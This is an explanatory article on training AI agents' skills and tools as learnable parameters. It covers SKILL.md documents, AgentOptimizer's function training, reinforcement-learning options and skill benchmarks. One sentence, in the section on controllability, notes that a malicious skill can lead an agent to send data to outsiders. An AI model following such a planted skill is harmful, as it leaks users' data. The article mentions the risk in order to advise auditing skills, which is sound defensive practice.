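# Training an agent's skills and tools as learned parameters

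## What does it mean to train an agent's skill instead of writing it?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps, calling tools and reading their output before it acts again. Usually a programmer writes a skill for the agent as a function, or an expert writes one as a page of instructions. Since about 2024, researchers have developed training procedures that produce skills instead. Such a procedure runs the agent on practice tasks, scores the results, and changes the skill to raise the scores. The skill may be a function, a text, or numbers inside or alongside the model. Several groups report large gains, and much of the argument in the field is about whether those gains hold on tasks not used in training.

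### Agents, harnesses, tools and skills

For example, a user might give a workbook to an agent that edits spreadsheets and ask it to put a running total of column A in column B. The agent's language model can only produce text, so it needs a harness, a program that prompts the model, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. Claude Code, Codex and OpenHands are harnesses. A tool is an external function the agent can call. Here the main tool is a Python interpreter with openpyxl, a library for reading and writing Excel files.

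A skill is a reusable procedure for a kind of task. In *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills*, Badhe, Shah and colleagues (2026) use web search to distinguish tools from skills. A bare search function is a tool, while a wrapper that checks for errors, falls back to an archived copy when a site does not respond and then extracts the text is a skill, because it contains a procedure. They also require skills to load only when a task calls for them, which excludes standing instructions such as "always answer in JSON". Their definition covers only skills outside the model. Including skills in model weights requires a wider definition that counts a procedure as a skill whatever form it takes.

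The running total looks trivial, but Wang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGrad*, use it to illustrate a typical failure. The agent fills column B with SUM formulas and saves the file. Because openpyxl writes formulas without calculating them, a program that then reads the cells finds no values there. A programmer could prevent this with a fixed function:

```python
from openpyxl import load_workbook

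def fill_running_total(path, sheet, source, target, first_row=2):
    book = load_workbook(path)
    ws = book[sheet]
    total = 0
    for row in range(first_row, ws.max_row + 1):
        total += ws[f"{source}{row}"].value or 0
        ws[f"{target}{row}"] = total
    book.save(path)
```

The function does the same thing every time, including in cases its programmer did not foresee. If column A contains formulas, openpyxl returns them as text and the addition fails. If someone has formatted empty rows below the data, the totals continue past the end of the table.

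The other common way to write a skill is as a document. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes the format that most harnesses now use, which the company released as an open standard on 18 December 2025. Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a skill as a folder with at least one file, SKILL.md. A short version for spreadsheets might read:

```markdown
---
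name: xlsx
description: Edits Excel workbooks. Use for any task that reads, fills or restructures an .xlsx file.
---
1. List the sheets, the headers and a few filled rows before writing.
2. Work out totals in Python and write the numbers, not formulas.
3. Reopen the saved file and check the target cells.
For grouped or missing headers, read references/layouts.md.
```

The lines between the dashes are the metadata, and the rest is the body. Optional folders contain scripts, reference documents and templates. The harness loads the skill in stages to save tokens, the words and parts of words that models process and providers charge for. At startup, it adds only the name and description of each installed skill to the prompt, about 100 tokens per skill. When a task seems to match, the agent opens SKILL.md and the whole body enters the prompt. The specification recommends keeping the body under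 5,000 tokens and 500 lines. Reference files stay on disk until the agent needs them. A script can run without its text entering the prompt, so the package could include the function above for cases where exact repetition matters.

### When a skill becomes a parameter

In machine learning, a parameter is something that can vary, that affects a score, and that a procedure changes to raise the score. The familiar example is a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The spreadsheet document already meets part of this definition, because its wording can vary and affects the share of tasks the agent solves. But when a person revises it on judgement alone, no procedure ties the revisions to the score.

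*Offline Training of Language Model Agents with Functions as Learnable Weights* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats an agent's code functions as its learnable parameters. After each round of practice, a language model adds, revises or removes functions. Microsoft's *SkillOpt* applies the same idea to documents. It describes the skill file as a trainable parameter outside a frozen model, whose weights stay unchanged.

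The general problem fits in one line. Write $M$ for the frozen model, $h$ for the harness, $x$ for a task and $s$ for the skill. In the notation of Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *SkillOpt*, a run $h(M, x, s)$ produces a trajectory, which is the full record of the attempt, and a score $r$ between 0 and 1. The aim is the skill with the highest average score over the tasks $\mathcal{D}$ that the agent will meet in use:

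$$s^{*} = \arg\max_{s}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\, r(h, M, x, s) \,\big]$$

The model and harness stay fixed, so any change in the average comes from the skill or from chance. When the skill is stored in the model's weights, the same formula applies, but $M$ is no longer fixed.

Nobody can compute that average, because the future tasks are not available. Zhang and colleagues use practice tasks as a stand-in, as most of machine learning does, but gains on practice tasks can be much larger than gains on new ones. On questions about tables, one of their agents improved from 30.0% to 66.7% on its practice questions and from 51.0% to 56.0% on unseen ones.

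Researchers therefore divide their tasks. The agent attempts the training set, and its trajectories there suggest changes to the skill. The validation set decides which version to keep. The test set stays hidden until training has finished and serves only to measure the result. If $C$ is the collection of candidate skills that came out of training, the choice is

$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_{s \in C}\ \frac{1}{|D_{\text{val}}|} \sum_{x \in D_{\text{val}}} r(h, M, x, s)$$

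and the figure to report is the average score of $\hat{s}$ on the test set.

The winning skill's validation score can't be used as the final result, because picking the highest score also selects for luck. Suppose ten candidate skills would each solve 60% of tasks in the long run, and each is tried on 20 validation tasks. If the outcomes are independent, the best of the ten will score about 76% on average, but it will still average only 60% on new tasks.

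For the spreadsheet skill, Wang and colleagues took tasks from SpreadsheetBench Verified, a collection of real questions from Excel forums with human-checked answers. They set aside 200 tasks as a training pool, 20 for validation and 120 for testing. Each training run used 40 tasks from the pool, all of which the agent had failed with the starting skill. Their own method skips validation to save money and keeps whatever skill it has after ten rounds. Only a rival method in the comparison used the 20 validation tasks.

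### The forms a trained skill can take

- A code function. Training rewrites functions like `fill_running_total`, adds new ones and deletes those that do not help.
- A text document. Training edits SKILL.md and its supporting files. In one run by Wang and colleagues, a 40-line spreadsheet skill grew to 157 lines and two reference files, with new rules about inspecting a workbook before changing it.
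- A token embedding. A language model represents every token as a list of numbers, called its embedding. Training can add a token that stands for one tool and learn only the numbers for that token.
- A detachable adapter. This is a small set of extra weights that an operator can load onto a frozen model and unload again. *LatentSkill* (2026) and *Parametric Skills* (2026) both produce adapters from a skill's text with a hypernetwork, a neural network whose output is the weights of another network.
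- The model's own weights. Training continues until the model can carry out the procedure with no skill document in its prompt, which is called internalisation. *LatentSkill* points to the drawback that individual skills then become hard to update, remove or combine.

### Numbers have gradients and text does not

Embeddings, adapters and model weights consist of numbers, and for numbers there is a standard way to improve. The gradient gives, for every number at once, the direction and rate at which the error changes when that number moves slightly. Training then takes a small step against it,

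$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \nabla L(\theta_t),$$

where $\theta$ is the list of numbers, $L$ the error and $\eta$ the size of the step, known as the learning rate. If the error varies smoothly and the step is small enough, the error on those training examples goes down.

The text of a skill can't be adjusted by small amounts the way a number can. Changing one word in a SKILL.md may do nothing, or it may reverse an instruction. *Bilevel Optimization of Agent Skills via Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the space of possible skills as discrete and combinatorial, with parts that depend on one another. For example, a detailed new section in SKILL.md can push the file over its token budget and force other material into a reference file. Every candidate also has to remain a valid skill folder. A language model therefore has to do the editing. It reads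 the trajectories and proposes a change in words or code, and the procedure then runs the agent again to see whether the score improved.

Many of these methods also borrow terms from gradient descent, such as "textual gradients", "momentum" and "learning rates". Wang and colleagues, who use the first two, call the correspondence conceptual rather than numeric. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested how much the analogy explains about training prompts, which is closely related to training skills. A language model criticised wrong answers, turned the criticism into advice about the prompt, and rewrote the prompt. If the advice worked like a gradient, training against a false answer key should produce a worse prompt. But they found no significant fall in accuracy across twelve comparisons on three sets of questions.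 Leaving out the answers altogether lowered accuracy on only one of the three sets.

Their explanation is that the rewriting mostly adds general habits, such as reasoning before answering or keeping to a format, and seldom a lesson from any one question. However, the half of the comparisons that used a validation step had only five repeats per setting, so each had a 12% chance of detecting even a large effect. The tasks were also single questions, whereas a failed spreadsheet run leaves commands, error messages and a wrong file, which provide more information than an answer key.

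The term "parameter" is close to literal for text and code, because a procedure changes the document to raise a score that depends on it. "Gradient" is a loose analogy, because an edit that looks sensible may not improve the score, and the only way to find out is to run the tasks again.

### Why not just write the skill?

Hand-written skills help on average. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks in fields from finance to cybersecurity, three times with expert-curated skills and three times without. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. More recent models still benefit. On 19 November 2026, Vals AI's *SkillsBench* (2026) listed gains of 17.6 to 25.4 percentage points for ten models, but it ranks 36 entries, and those ten may be the ones that gained most.

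Gains varied widely around the average. In the results of Li and colleagues, one combination gained 4.1 points and another 25.7. Natural science tasks gained 28.8 points, while mathematics and operations research tasks gained 9.7. The agents did worse with the skill on 13 of the 87 tasks. Some skills prescribed a needlessly heavy method, some replaced a better approach that the model would have taken by default, and some sent the agent to software it could not debug. The most exhaustive skills added only 0.7 points, compared with 21.5 for those of standard length.

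A skill that helps one model can also make another perform worse. Yang and colleagues tested a human-written skill on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. With the skill, GPT-5.5's score rose from 83.6% to 91.8%, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 73.1% to 56.7%. Someone writing skills by hand would have to write and test a version for each model, which is the work training is supposed to take over.

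Asking a model to write the skill in one go has worked badly so far. When Li and colleagues had agents write their own skills before starting, all three combinations they tried scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skill. Part of the loss came from the setup, because some agents never found the files they had written. The spreadsheet tests by Wang and colleagues did not have that problem, and model-written skills still lowered scores. GPT-5.4 solved 75 of the 120 test tasks with no skill, 67 with a model-written skill and 72 with one downloaded from a public repository. GPT-4.1 solved 53, 44 and 40 respectively. With the downloaded skill, GPT-5.4's drop of three tasks could easily be chance, but GPT-4.1's drop of 13 is harder to dismiss.

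The headline gain of 16.6 points probably overstates the benefit on ordinary work, because Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) adds that nearly all the evidence comes from agents that start without memory and receive the right skill for the task, whereas in practice an agent picks from whatever library is installed and often carries memory from earlier jobs. Scores from different papers are also not always comparable. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) reports that only 79 of the current 87 tasks appear in an earlier set of 86, and that some of those 79 have changed.

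Another reason to train something outside the model is that developers may be unable to train the model itself. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model's weights, requires either the weights or a provider that offers the service. According to an email quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, OpenAI notified developers on 7 May 2026 that it is winding down its self-serve fine-tuning platform, and existing active customers can start new training jobs only until 6 January 2027. The choice of models was already narrow. A developer in another thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, counted only variants of GPT-4.1 and the model o4-mini. Anyone can still fine-tune a model with downloadable weights, but Badhe and colleagues argue that company procedures and software interfaces change too fast for retraining to keep up.

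Token use, however, is a reason to put skills into weights. Li and colleagues measured about 767,000 public skills and found a median SKILL.md of roughly 1,200 tokens. If a harness sends the whole conversation to the model at every step, the model processes that text 40 times in a 40-step task, for a total of 48,000 tokens before any discount for repetition. A library of 200 installed skills adds about 20,000 tokens of names and descriptions before work begins. Training a skill document does not remove this overhead and may make the document longer, as it did with the spreadsheet skill. An adapter or an internalised skill removes the text from the prompt, but then nobody can simply open the skill and read it.

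### Controllability, interpretability and evaluation

That drawback is the reason to judge a trained skill on more than its score. Controllability is how well the people responsible for an agent can limit, correct or remove a skill and predict the result. They can delete a single line of a SKILL.md or the whole folder, whereas an adapter can be removed whole but has no lines to edit. Control matters for security as well as quality. Anthropic warns that a malicious skill can lead an agent to send data to outsiders, and advises users to audit any skill from a less trusted source before installing it.

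Such an audit depends on interpretability, the degree to which a person can tell from the skill itself what it will make the agent do. Text has an advantage here, but a smaller one than it seems, because a reader can understand the rule "reopen the saved file and check the target cells" and still not know whether the agent obeys it. Li and colleagues saw agents in some harnesses acknowledge a skill's content and then not use it.

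Evaluation measures what a skill adds on tasks that weren't used to train or select it. The basic design is a paired comparison, which runs the same model and harness on the same tasks with and without the skill. But the skill also adds text to the prompt, and Li and colleagues accept that the extra text alone could account for some of their gain. They call for comparisons against random or irrelevant text of the same length.

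## How did reinforcement learning make skills trainable before language models?

The idea of a trainable skill comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. An agent there is any program that chooses actions, such as one that controls a simulated robot or plays a video game. At each step it observes a state, picks an action and receives a reward, which is often zero until the task is finished. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. If the policy is a neural network, training can adjust its weights using gradients.

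Such a policy chooses one small step at a time. A robot crossing a building may issue thousands of motor commands before any reward arrives, and that reward gives little information about which commands helped. Researchers therefore looked for longer units of behaviour that an agent could choose as a whole, an idea they call temporal abstraction.

### Options

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave the definition of a skill that most later work uses, which they called an option. An option has a set of states in which it may start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a stopping rule $\beta(s)$, the probability that it ends on reaching state $s$. In their example, an option for opening a door can start wherever there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob and turn it, and it stops when the door is open. An ordinary action is a one-step option, so a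 planner can choose between single actions and longer options in the same way.

To compare them, the planner needs the value of an option that lasts several steps. Suppose option $o$ starts in state $s$, runs for $k$ steps with rewards $r_1$ to $r_k$, and ends in state $s'$. With a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less, its value is

$$Q(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_k + \gamma^{k}\, V(s') \,\big]$$

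where $V(s')$ is the value of being in the state where the option ends. Say an option takes a robot to a doorway in five steps, with no reward on the way, and being at the doorway is worth 10. At a discount of 0.9 the option is worth $0.9^5 \times 10 \approx 5.9$. A second option that takes two steps to a state worth 7 comes to $0.9^2 \times 7 \approx 5.7$, so the planner prefers the longer walk. It never has to consider the five steps separately.

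Sutton and colleagues tested this on a grid of four rooms joined by doorways. They wrote two options for each room, one leading to each exit. Their planner worked in sweeps, each updating every cell's value from the values of the places the agent could reach next. With single actions, correct values spread outward from the goal by one cell per sweep. With the doorway options, every cell had an accurate value after two sweeps. The goal in that test was a doorway. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the doorway options alone could not reach it, so the planner also needed single actions.

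### Learning the option and its stopping rule

The doorway options worked because people had already decided that doorways matter. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) removed that step. The designer sets only the number of options, and the agent learns their policies, their stopping rules and a policy for choosing among them from the task reward.

The "critic" estimates two quantities. $Q_\Omega(s,\omega)$ is the value of continuing with the current option $\omega$, and $V_\Omega(s)$ is the value of choosing an option afresh. After each action the agent corrects these estimates using the reward it received. It then makes actions that led to high value more likely within the current option. Finally it adjusts the parameters $\vartheta$ of the stopping rule:

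$$\vartheta \leftarrow \vartheta - \alpha\, \frac{\partial \beta_{\omega}(s')}{\partial \vartheta}\,\big(Q_\Omega(s',\omega) - V_\Omega(s')\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate. If continuing is worth 5.9 and a fresh choice is worth 6.4, the difference is negative, so the update makes the option more likely to stop in that state. If continuing is worth more, the update makes stopping less likely.

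In the four rooms, the learned options tended to stop near doorways, although nobody had told the agent about them. When Bacon and colleagues moved the goal after 1,000 episodes, their agent recovered faster than two agents that used only single actions. They also trained agents with eight options on each of four Atari games, and these beat DQN, an earlier system that chooses single actions, on three. When they used only two options in the submarine game Seaquest, one specialised in moving up and the other in moving down.

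### Why options collapse

Bacon and colleagues found that their stopping rule tended to shorten options over time. Sutton and colleagues had already noted that an agent can ultimately do just as well with single actions, so the reward alone gives no reason to keep an option running. Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, explain how the shortening follows from the mathematics. If the agent always picks the option with the highest estimated value when it chooses again, continuing the current option can never be worth more than choosing again. The difference in the update is then zero or negative, so training can raise the stopping probability but never lower it.

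An option can also fail in the opposite way, by never stopping and taking over the whole task. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) points out that both failures turn the method back into ordinary reinforcement learning, with either single actions or a single policy.

The usual remedy is to penalize switching between options. In the Atari experiments, Bacon and colleagues added 0.01 to the difference between the current option's value and the best option's value, so that an option within 0.01 of the best would continue. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) uses a more general version called a deliberation cost, the margin by which a new option must beat the current one to replace it. *The Termination Critic* (2019) instead trains the stopping rule for predictability, separately from the reward.

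Liu and Jing doubt that learned stopping caused the gains. The main evidence for option-critic in the four rooms was that agents with more options reach the goal faster. In one version of the task, going from one option to eight cut the average number of steps to the goal from 963 to 117. The average still fell from 963 to 123 when Liu and Jing forced every option to stop after one step. The problem was instead that the policy inside an option hardly explored. A typical option had settled on a wrong action in about 59% of states. Extra options were no better individually, but they failed in different states, so the share of states where all of them failed dropped from 59% to 4%. Under the original reward, adding some random actions in the second half of training cut the steps an agent with one option needed from 307 to 55.

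The learned stopping rule did affect journey length under that reward, shortening journeys by 12% to 24% with two options and lengthening them by 11% to 37% with eight. The diagnosis of stuck states comes from a 104-cell grid where the best actions are known exactly, which is not the case in larger tasks. Even so, the result is a warning for anyone evaluating a set of skills, because adding more skills can raise a score by compensating for a fault in the learner that has a simpler fix.

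### One skill for many tasks

An option is a single policy, but many skills come in endless variations. da Silva, Konidaris and Barto (2012), in *Learning Parameterized Skills*, give the example of a footballer who must kick with different force towards different places, including combinations never practised. They define a parameterised skill as a function

$$\Theta : T \to \mathbb{R}^{N}$$

that takes a description of the task from the space $T$ and returns the $N$ numbers that define a policy for it. Their procedure has four steps:

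1. Draw some practice tasks and learn a separate policy for each.
2. Examine the policies to see whether they fall into separate families.
3. Train a classifier that picks the right family for a new task.
4. Within each family, fit a model that predicts each policy parameter from the task description.

The experiment used a simulated arm that throws darts at targets on the walls and ceiling. The task description was the target's position, given as two numbers, and each policy had 37 parameters. The good policies formed two families, one for targets on the left and one for targets on the right, with an abrupt change in parameters for targets directly above the arm. A single smooth model would have blended two different throwing movements. Learning a new target from scratch took 22 policy updates on average. Starting from the policy the skill predicted reduced this to 4 updates after nine practice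 targets and 2 after twenty or more. Without further updates, the predicted policy was less accurate, missing by an average of 30 cm after 24 practice targets.

The hypernetworks that generate adapters do the same kind of mapping on a much larger scale, taking a skill's text as input instead of the target's position. In the dart example, a person can understand the function's input, because people chose the coordinates, but can't read its 37 output numbers in the same way.

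### Skills without a reward

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, went further and removed the task. Their method, DIAYN, gives the policy a label $z$ at the start of each episode, and the behaviour under each label is one skill. A second network, the discriminator, tries to guess the label from the states the agent visits. The skills learn to make that guess easy, so they have to go to different places. The full objective is

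$$\mathcal{F} = I(S;Z) + \mathcal{H}[A \mid S] - I(A;Z \mid S)$$

where $S$, $A$ and $Z$ stand for states, actions and labels. The first term is the mutual information between states and labels, which measures how much knowing the state reduces uncertainty about which skill is running. The second rewards varied actions across the skills taken together. The third subtracts whatever the actions reveal about the label once the state is known, so skills can't earn credit for movements that change nothing in the world. The same expression can be written as

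$$\mathcal{F} = \mathcal{H}[Z] - \mathcal{H}[Z \mid S] + \mathcal{H}[A \mid S, Z]$$

The method should use all the labels, make each one easy to infer from the state, and otherwise let every skill act as randomly as possible.

At every step the agent receives a substitute reward, $\log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$, where $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability the discriminator assigns to the true label $z$ in state $s$, and $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing that label. With four equally likely skills, the agent receives $\ln(0.9/0.25) \approx 1.3$ in a state where the discriminator gives the true label a 90% probability. The reward is zero if that probability is 25%, and negative if it is lower. Eysenbach and colleagues keep the labels equally likely throughout training. An earlier method also learned the label probabilities and soon used only a handful of its skills, much as a single option can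 take over.

Without any task reward, a simulated two-legged runner learned to run forwards and backwards, do flips and fall over. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, but none of its skills made it walk in a straight line. Some skills were useful starting points for later training on a real task, but falling over scores no worse than running under this objective, provided the discriminator can recognise it.

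Later papers found that learning distinct skills doesn't guarantee good exploration either. *Explore, Discover and Learn* (2020) shows that this type of reward is higher for known states than for new ones, so the skills leave much of the environment unvisited. *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (2024) adds that two sets of skills can have equal mutual information even when one explores better.

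### Learned options inside sequence models

Since late 2025, several groups have returned to these ideas and applied them inside transformers and similar networks. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) first trained a model to predict the next action in recordings of expert agents. The experts visited coloured squares in a set order, moving on a grid or controlling a simulated ant, and the recordings did not include their goals. The team then froze the model and added a second network, the metacontroller, which changes the model's activations partway through its layers. A learned gate controls whether each step keeps the current change or switches to a new one, so each change works like an option.

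The metacontroller also learned by predicting actions, with a penalty on how much information it passed to the model. Over training, its gate came to open almost exactly when the expert turned to a new goal. Kobayashi and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the choice of internal changes, giving a reward only for completing a longer sequence in a new order. Sampling from the original model succeeded about once in a million attempts, and standard reinforcement learning failed to learn within a million episodes. The new method reached a high success rate.

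They also ran a version that switched at every step, and it failed to learn, whereas Liu and Jing got the opposite result with a similar control. Long units therefore seem to matter when a task is a chain of subgoals with one reward at the end. But the tasks in this experiment were designed that way, and the method has not yet been tried on a large language model.

*Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Shen and Henderson, 2026) applied option-critic with a deliberation cost to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight language model. Each layer of the model has 32 subnetworks called experts and uses four of them per token. An option was a set of 16 experts that could be active, and the aim was to save memory by changing the set rarely. The share of tokens at which the set changed fell from more than 50% to under 5%. Accuracy fell from 71.5% to 64.0% on the mathematics problems in MATH and from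 79.5% to 72.5% on the exam questions in MMLU. With sets of eight experts, MATH accuracy dropped to 27.5%. These results come from one training run per setting and 200 questions per benchmark.

Collapse has also recurred in language model agents. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies HiPER, a method that trains a language model to write a subgoal, such as heating an object, and to decide each turn whether to keep it. By the end of training, HiPER agents were discarding a subgoal after a single turn on more than half of all turns. The remedy, STAC, adds small penalties for switching too soon and for holding on too long. With the small model Qwen3-0.6B, success rose from 83.3% to 91.4% on the household tasks of ALFWorld and from 61.4% to 69.3% on WebShop, a simulated shopping site.

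Those figures come from the checkpoint with the best validation score, which also selects for luck. At the end of training, the gains were 7.8 and 11.0 points. With three runs per method, the 95% interval for the ALFWorld gain runs from −0.3 to 15.9 points.

### What the learned units correspond to

These methods showed that training can produce a skill end to end, including when to stop. None of their objectives requires the skill to be one that a person would name. Some of the learned skills are easy to recognise, such as the options that stop at doorways or move a submarine up and down, but others, such as a set of 16 experts, have no obvious description.

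The clearest evidence comes from Kobayashi and colleagues, who also trained the metacontroller and the underlying model together on the same objective. For most strengths of the information penalty, the gate then switched once at the start and never again. Training still minimised the objective, but the switching no longer matched the experts' goals. HiPER's subgoals are readable because a language model writes them in words, but the agents still dropped most of them too early. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) write in their overview of the field, *Discovering Temporal Structure*, that it is still unclear what counts as good structure.

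## How can an agent's code functions be trained while the model stays fixed?

A programmer can read a code function line by line, unlike a learned set of 16 experts. Zhang and colleagues treat such functions as "learnable weights" and train them with AgentOptimizer, a second language model that edits them.

### How AgentOptimizer works

AgentOptimizer trains a set of functions together, because the value of one function depends on which others the agent has. Write $S_{\mathcal{F}}$ for an agent with the function set $\mathcal{F}$, and let $\ell(S_{\mathcal{F}}, x)$ be 1 if it fails task $x$ and 0 if it succeeds. With practice tasks standing in for future ones, training minimises the failure rate on $n$ training tasks,

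$$\hat{\mathcal{F}} = \arg\min_{\mathcal{F} \subset \mathcal{V}}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(S_{\mathcal{F}}, x_i)$$

where $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function the optimiser could write.

The agent starts with only a Python interpreter and attempts all the training tasks. The optimiser model then reads the trajectories, a table of which tasks succeeded, and the current functions. It can then add a function, revise one, remove one, or end the update. To add or revise a function, it must supply a name, a description, the arguments, the packages to import and the code. The agent relies on the description to decide when to call the function. Each update allows at most three actions, much like the edit budgets used when training text.

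An update can make the agent worse, so Zhang and colleagues added two safeguards. With roll-back, the agent attempts the training tasks again using the new functions, and the procedure restores the old set if the score falls. The rejected set and its score go into a failure record, which is included in the optimiser's input on its next attempt. Any improvement clears the record. Early stopping ends training after ten updates in a row without improvement.

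### One round of training

The following round is invented, but it is modelled on an equation solver that AgentOptimizer wrote for algebra problems. Suppose the agent already has this function and solves 11 of 20 training problems:

```python
from sympy import parse_expr, solve, symbols

def solve_equation(equation, variable):
    left, right = equation.split("=")
    return solve(parse_expr(left) - float(right), symbols(variable))
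```

1. In one failed trajectory, the agent passed in `3*x + 4 = x + 10`. The function tried to convert `x + 10` to a number and raised an error.
2. The optimiser reads the error and chooses to revise the function. It replaces `float(right)` with `parse_expr(right)`, so that the variable can appear on both sides. It then terminates the update.
3. The agent attempts all 20 problems again. If it now solves 12, the new version stays and the failure record is empty.
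4. If it solves only 10, roll-back restores the old version. The revised one enters the failure record with a score of 50%, and the optimiser tries something else.

The revised function correctly returns 3 for this equation. It still fails on `3x + 4 = x + 10`, because SymPy's parser requires a multiplication sign between 3 and x. The optimiser gets no signal to fix this unless a training problem exposes the failure.

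### Results in 2024

Zhang and colleagues trained two agents. One, which they call GPT-4+, is GPT-4 with function calling and a code interpreter. The other uses ReAct, a scheme in which the model alternates written reasoning with actions. On MATH, they used 20 training and 80 test problems in each of seven categories. On GAIA, a set of real-world questions for general assistants, and TabMWP, a set of word problems about tables, they used 10 training and 100 test tasks each. GPT-4 wrote the functions in every experiment, but on TabMWP both agents ran on the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo.

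| Agent and tasks | Training score | Test score | Test gain (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4+, GAIA | 10% to 30% | 16% to 23% | 7 | 5.6 |
| ReAct, GAIA | 20% to 40% | 12% to 18% | 6 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4+, TabMWP | 30% to 66.7% | 51% to 56% | 5 | 7.0 |
| ReAct, TabMWP | 63.3% to 73.3% | 59% to 70% | 11 | 6.7 |

The last column does not come from the paper. It treats the samples before and after training as independent.

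On MATH, test scores rose in 11 of 14 cases. The largest gain was in number theory, where GPT-4+ improved from 56.3% to 67.5%. In algebra, both agents solved one fewer problem than before, and ReAct's prealgebra score stayed at 87.5%.

Zhang and colleagues then tested the method with parts removed on three categories where GPT-4+ had gained. Without roll-back and early stopping, it scored 2.5 to 3.8 points lower than with the full method, or two to three problems in each category. When the optimiser rewrote the whole function set at every step, scores fell by 6.3 to 10 points, and in two categories the agent did worse than with no training. Because they picked these categories for their large gains, luck probably raised the full method's scores there.

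More training data generally did not help. The optimiser has to fit all the trajectories into its prompt, so Zhang and colleagues drew small batches from 100 intermediate algebra problems. Only one of four batch sizes gave a slight improvement, and batches of 20 lowered the test score by 7.8 points. They suspect that the changing examples kept the optimiser from settling on stable functions.

They also compared their agents with CREATOR and CRAFT, two earlier methods that create tools without repeated training. On TabMWP, the trained agents scored 56% and 70%, against 30% for CREATOR and 38.5% for CRAFT, but the agents had already scored 51% and 59% before training, so most of their lead was there before training began.

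### How much of the gain is noise?

For GPT-4+ on GAIA, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.16 \times 0.84}{100} + \frac{0.23 \times 0.77}{100}} \approx 0.056$$

or 5.6 points. A 95% interval for the 7-point gain therefore runs from about −4 to 18 points. None of the four gains in the table reaches two standard errors.

The agents answered the same questions before and after training, so a paired analysis could show more clearly whether the gains were luck, but the paper gives only the totals. A net gain of seven questions would be unlikely to be luck if training corrected seven answers and spoiled none, but could easily be luck if it corrected 17 and spoiled ten. The four gains average 7.25 points with a standard error of about 3.1, and most of the MATH categories also improved. Some real benefit is therefore likely, but its size on any one kind of task is very uncertain.

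Roll-back does little to guard against updates that succeed by luck, because it scores each update on the same tasks used to produce it. A function that works only on those tasks will pass, whereas a validation gate would test it on separate ones. With so few tasks, scores can also rise by chance. If an agent had a 20% chance of solving each of ten tasks, an update with no effect would still raise its score 39% of the time.

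The paper is also inconsistent about what happens when an update leaves the score unchanged. In the text, an update is withdrawn if the score drops, but in the pseudocode it is kept only if the score rises. This matters for counting and probability, where GPT-4+'s training score stayed at 65% while its test score rose from 72.5% to 76.3%. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that functions can help on new problems without helping on the training ones. Under the pseudocode, however, no new function would have been kept, so the three extra test problems solved would be due to chance.

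An appendix offers a theoretical guarantee. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it limits how far the trained functions' expected failure rate can exceed the best possible one:

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\beta \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $\beta$ is the range of the loss, which is 1 for pass or fail. With 20 training tasks and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is 61 percentage points, too wide to be informative. The proof also relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to a function set fixed in advance, but this set was chosen for its score on the same tasks.

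### Do agents reuse the functions they learn?

In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) list AgentOptimizer among several systems that researchers had judged mainly by accuracy. They point out that a strong model can ignore a useless library and still answer correctly. To see whether models reuse what is in their libraries, they examined two other systems that build libraries for mathematics.

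TroVE generates 15 programs for each MATH problem and takes the majority answer. Five programs don't use its function library, five add a helper function to it, and five use functions already in it. Across 3,201 problems, the final libraries contained 15 functions. Correct solutions reused only two of them, three times in total. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues turned off library use but kept the 15 attempts, accuracy rose in three of the four categories they tested.

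In the original comparison, TroVE scored 20% and a version without a library scored 12%. In *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) gave the simpler version the same 15 attempts as TroVE, and it scored 24%. TroVE scored 25% after they corrected an error in how it selected answers, so nearly all of its apparent advantage came from extra attempts.

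LEGO-Prover, which builds a library of lemmas for formal proofs, showed the same pattern. It learned more than 20,000 lemmas, but *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell et al., 2025) found only one reused word for word in its released solutions. The paper suggests that the lemmas are too specific to be useful in other problems.

AgentOptimizer does not rely on majority voting, and its agents did call their functions. Successful calls rose from 11 to 23 on MATH and from 19 to 41 on TabMWP between the second and last rounds of training. Zhang and colleagues describe cases in which a function led to the right answer, but they do not count how many of the test gains depended on one. Some functions are also so simple that GPT-4 could write nearly all of their code on the spot. For example, `calculate_range` only subtracts the smallest number in a list from the largest.

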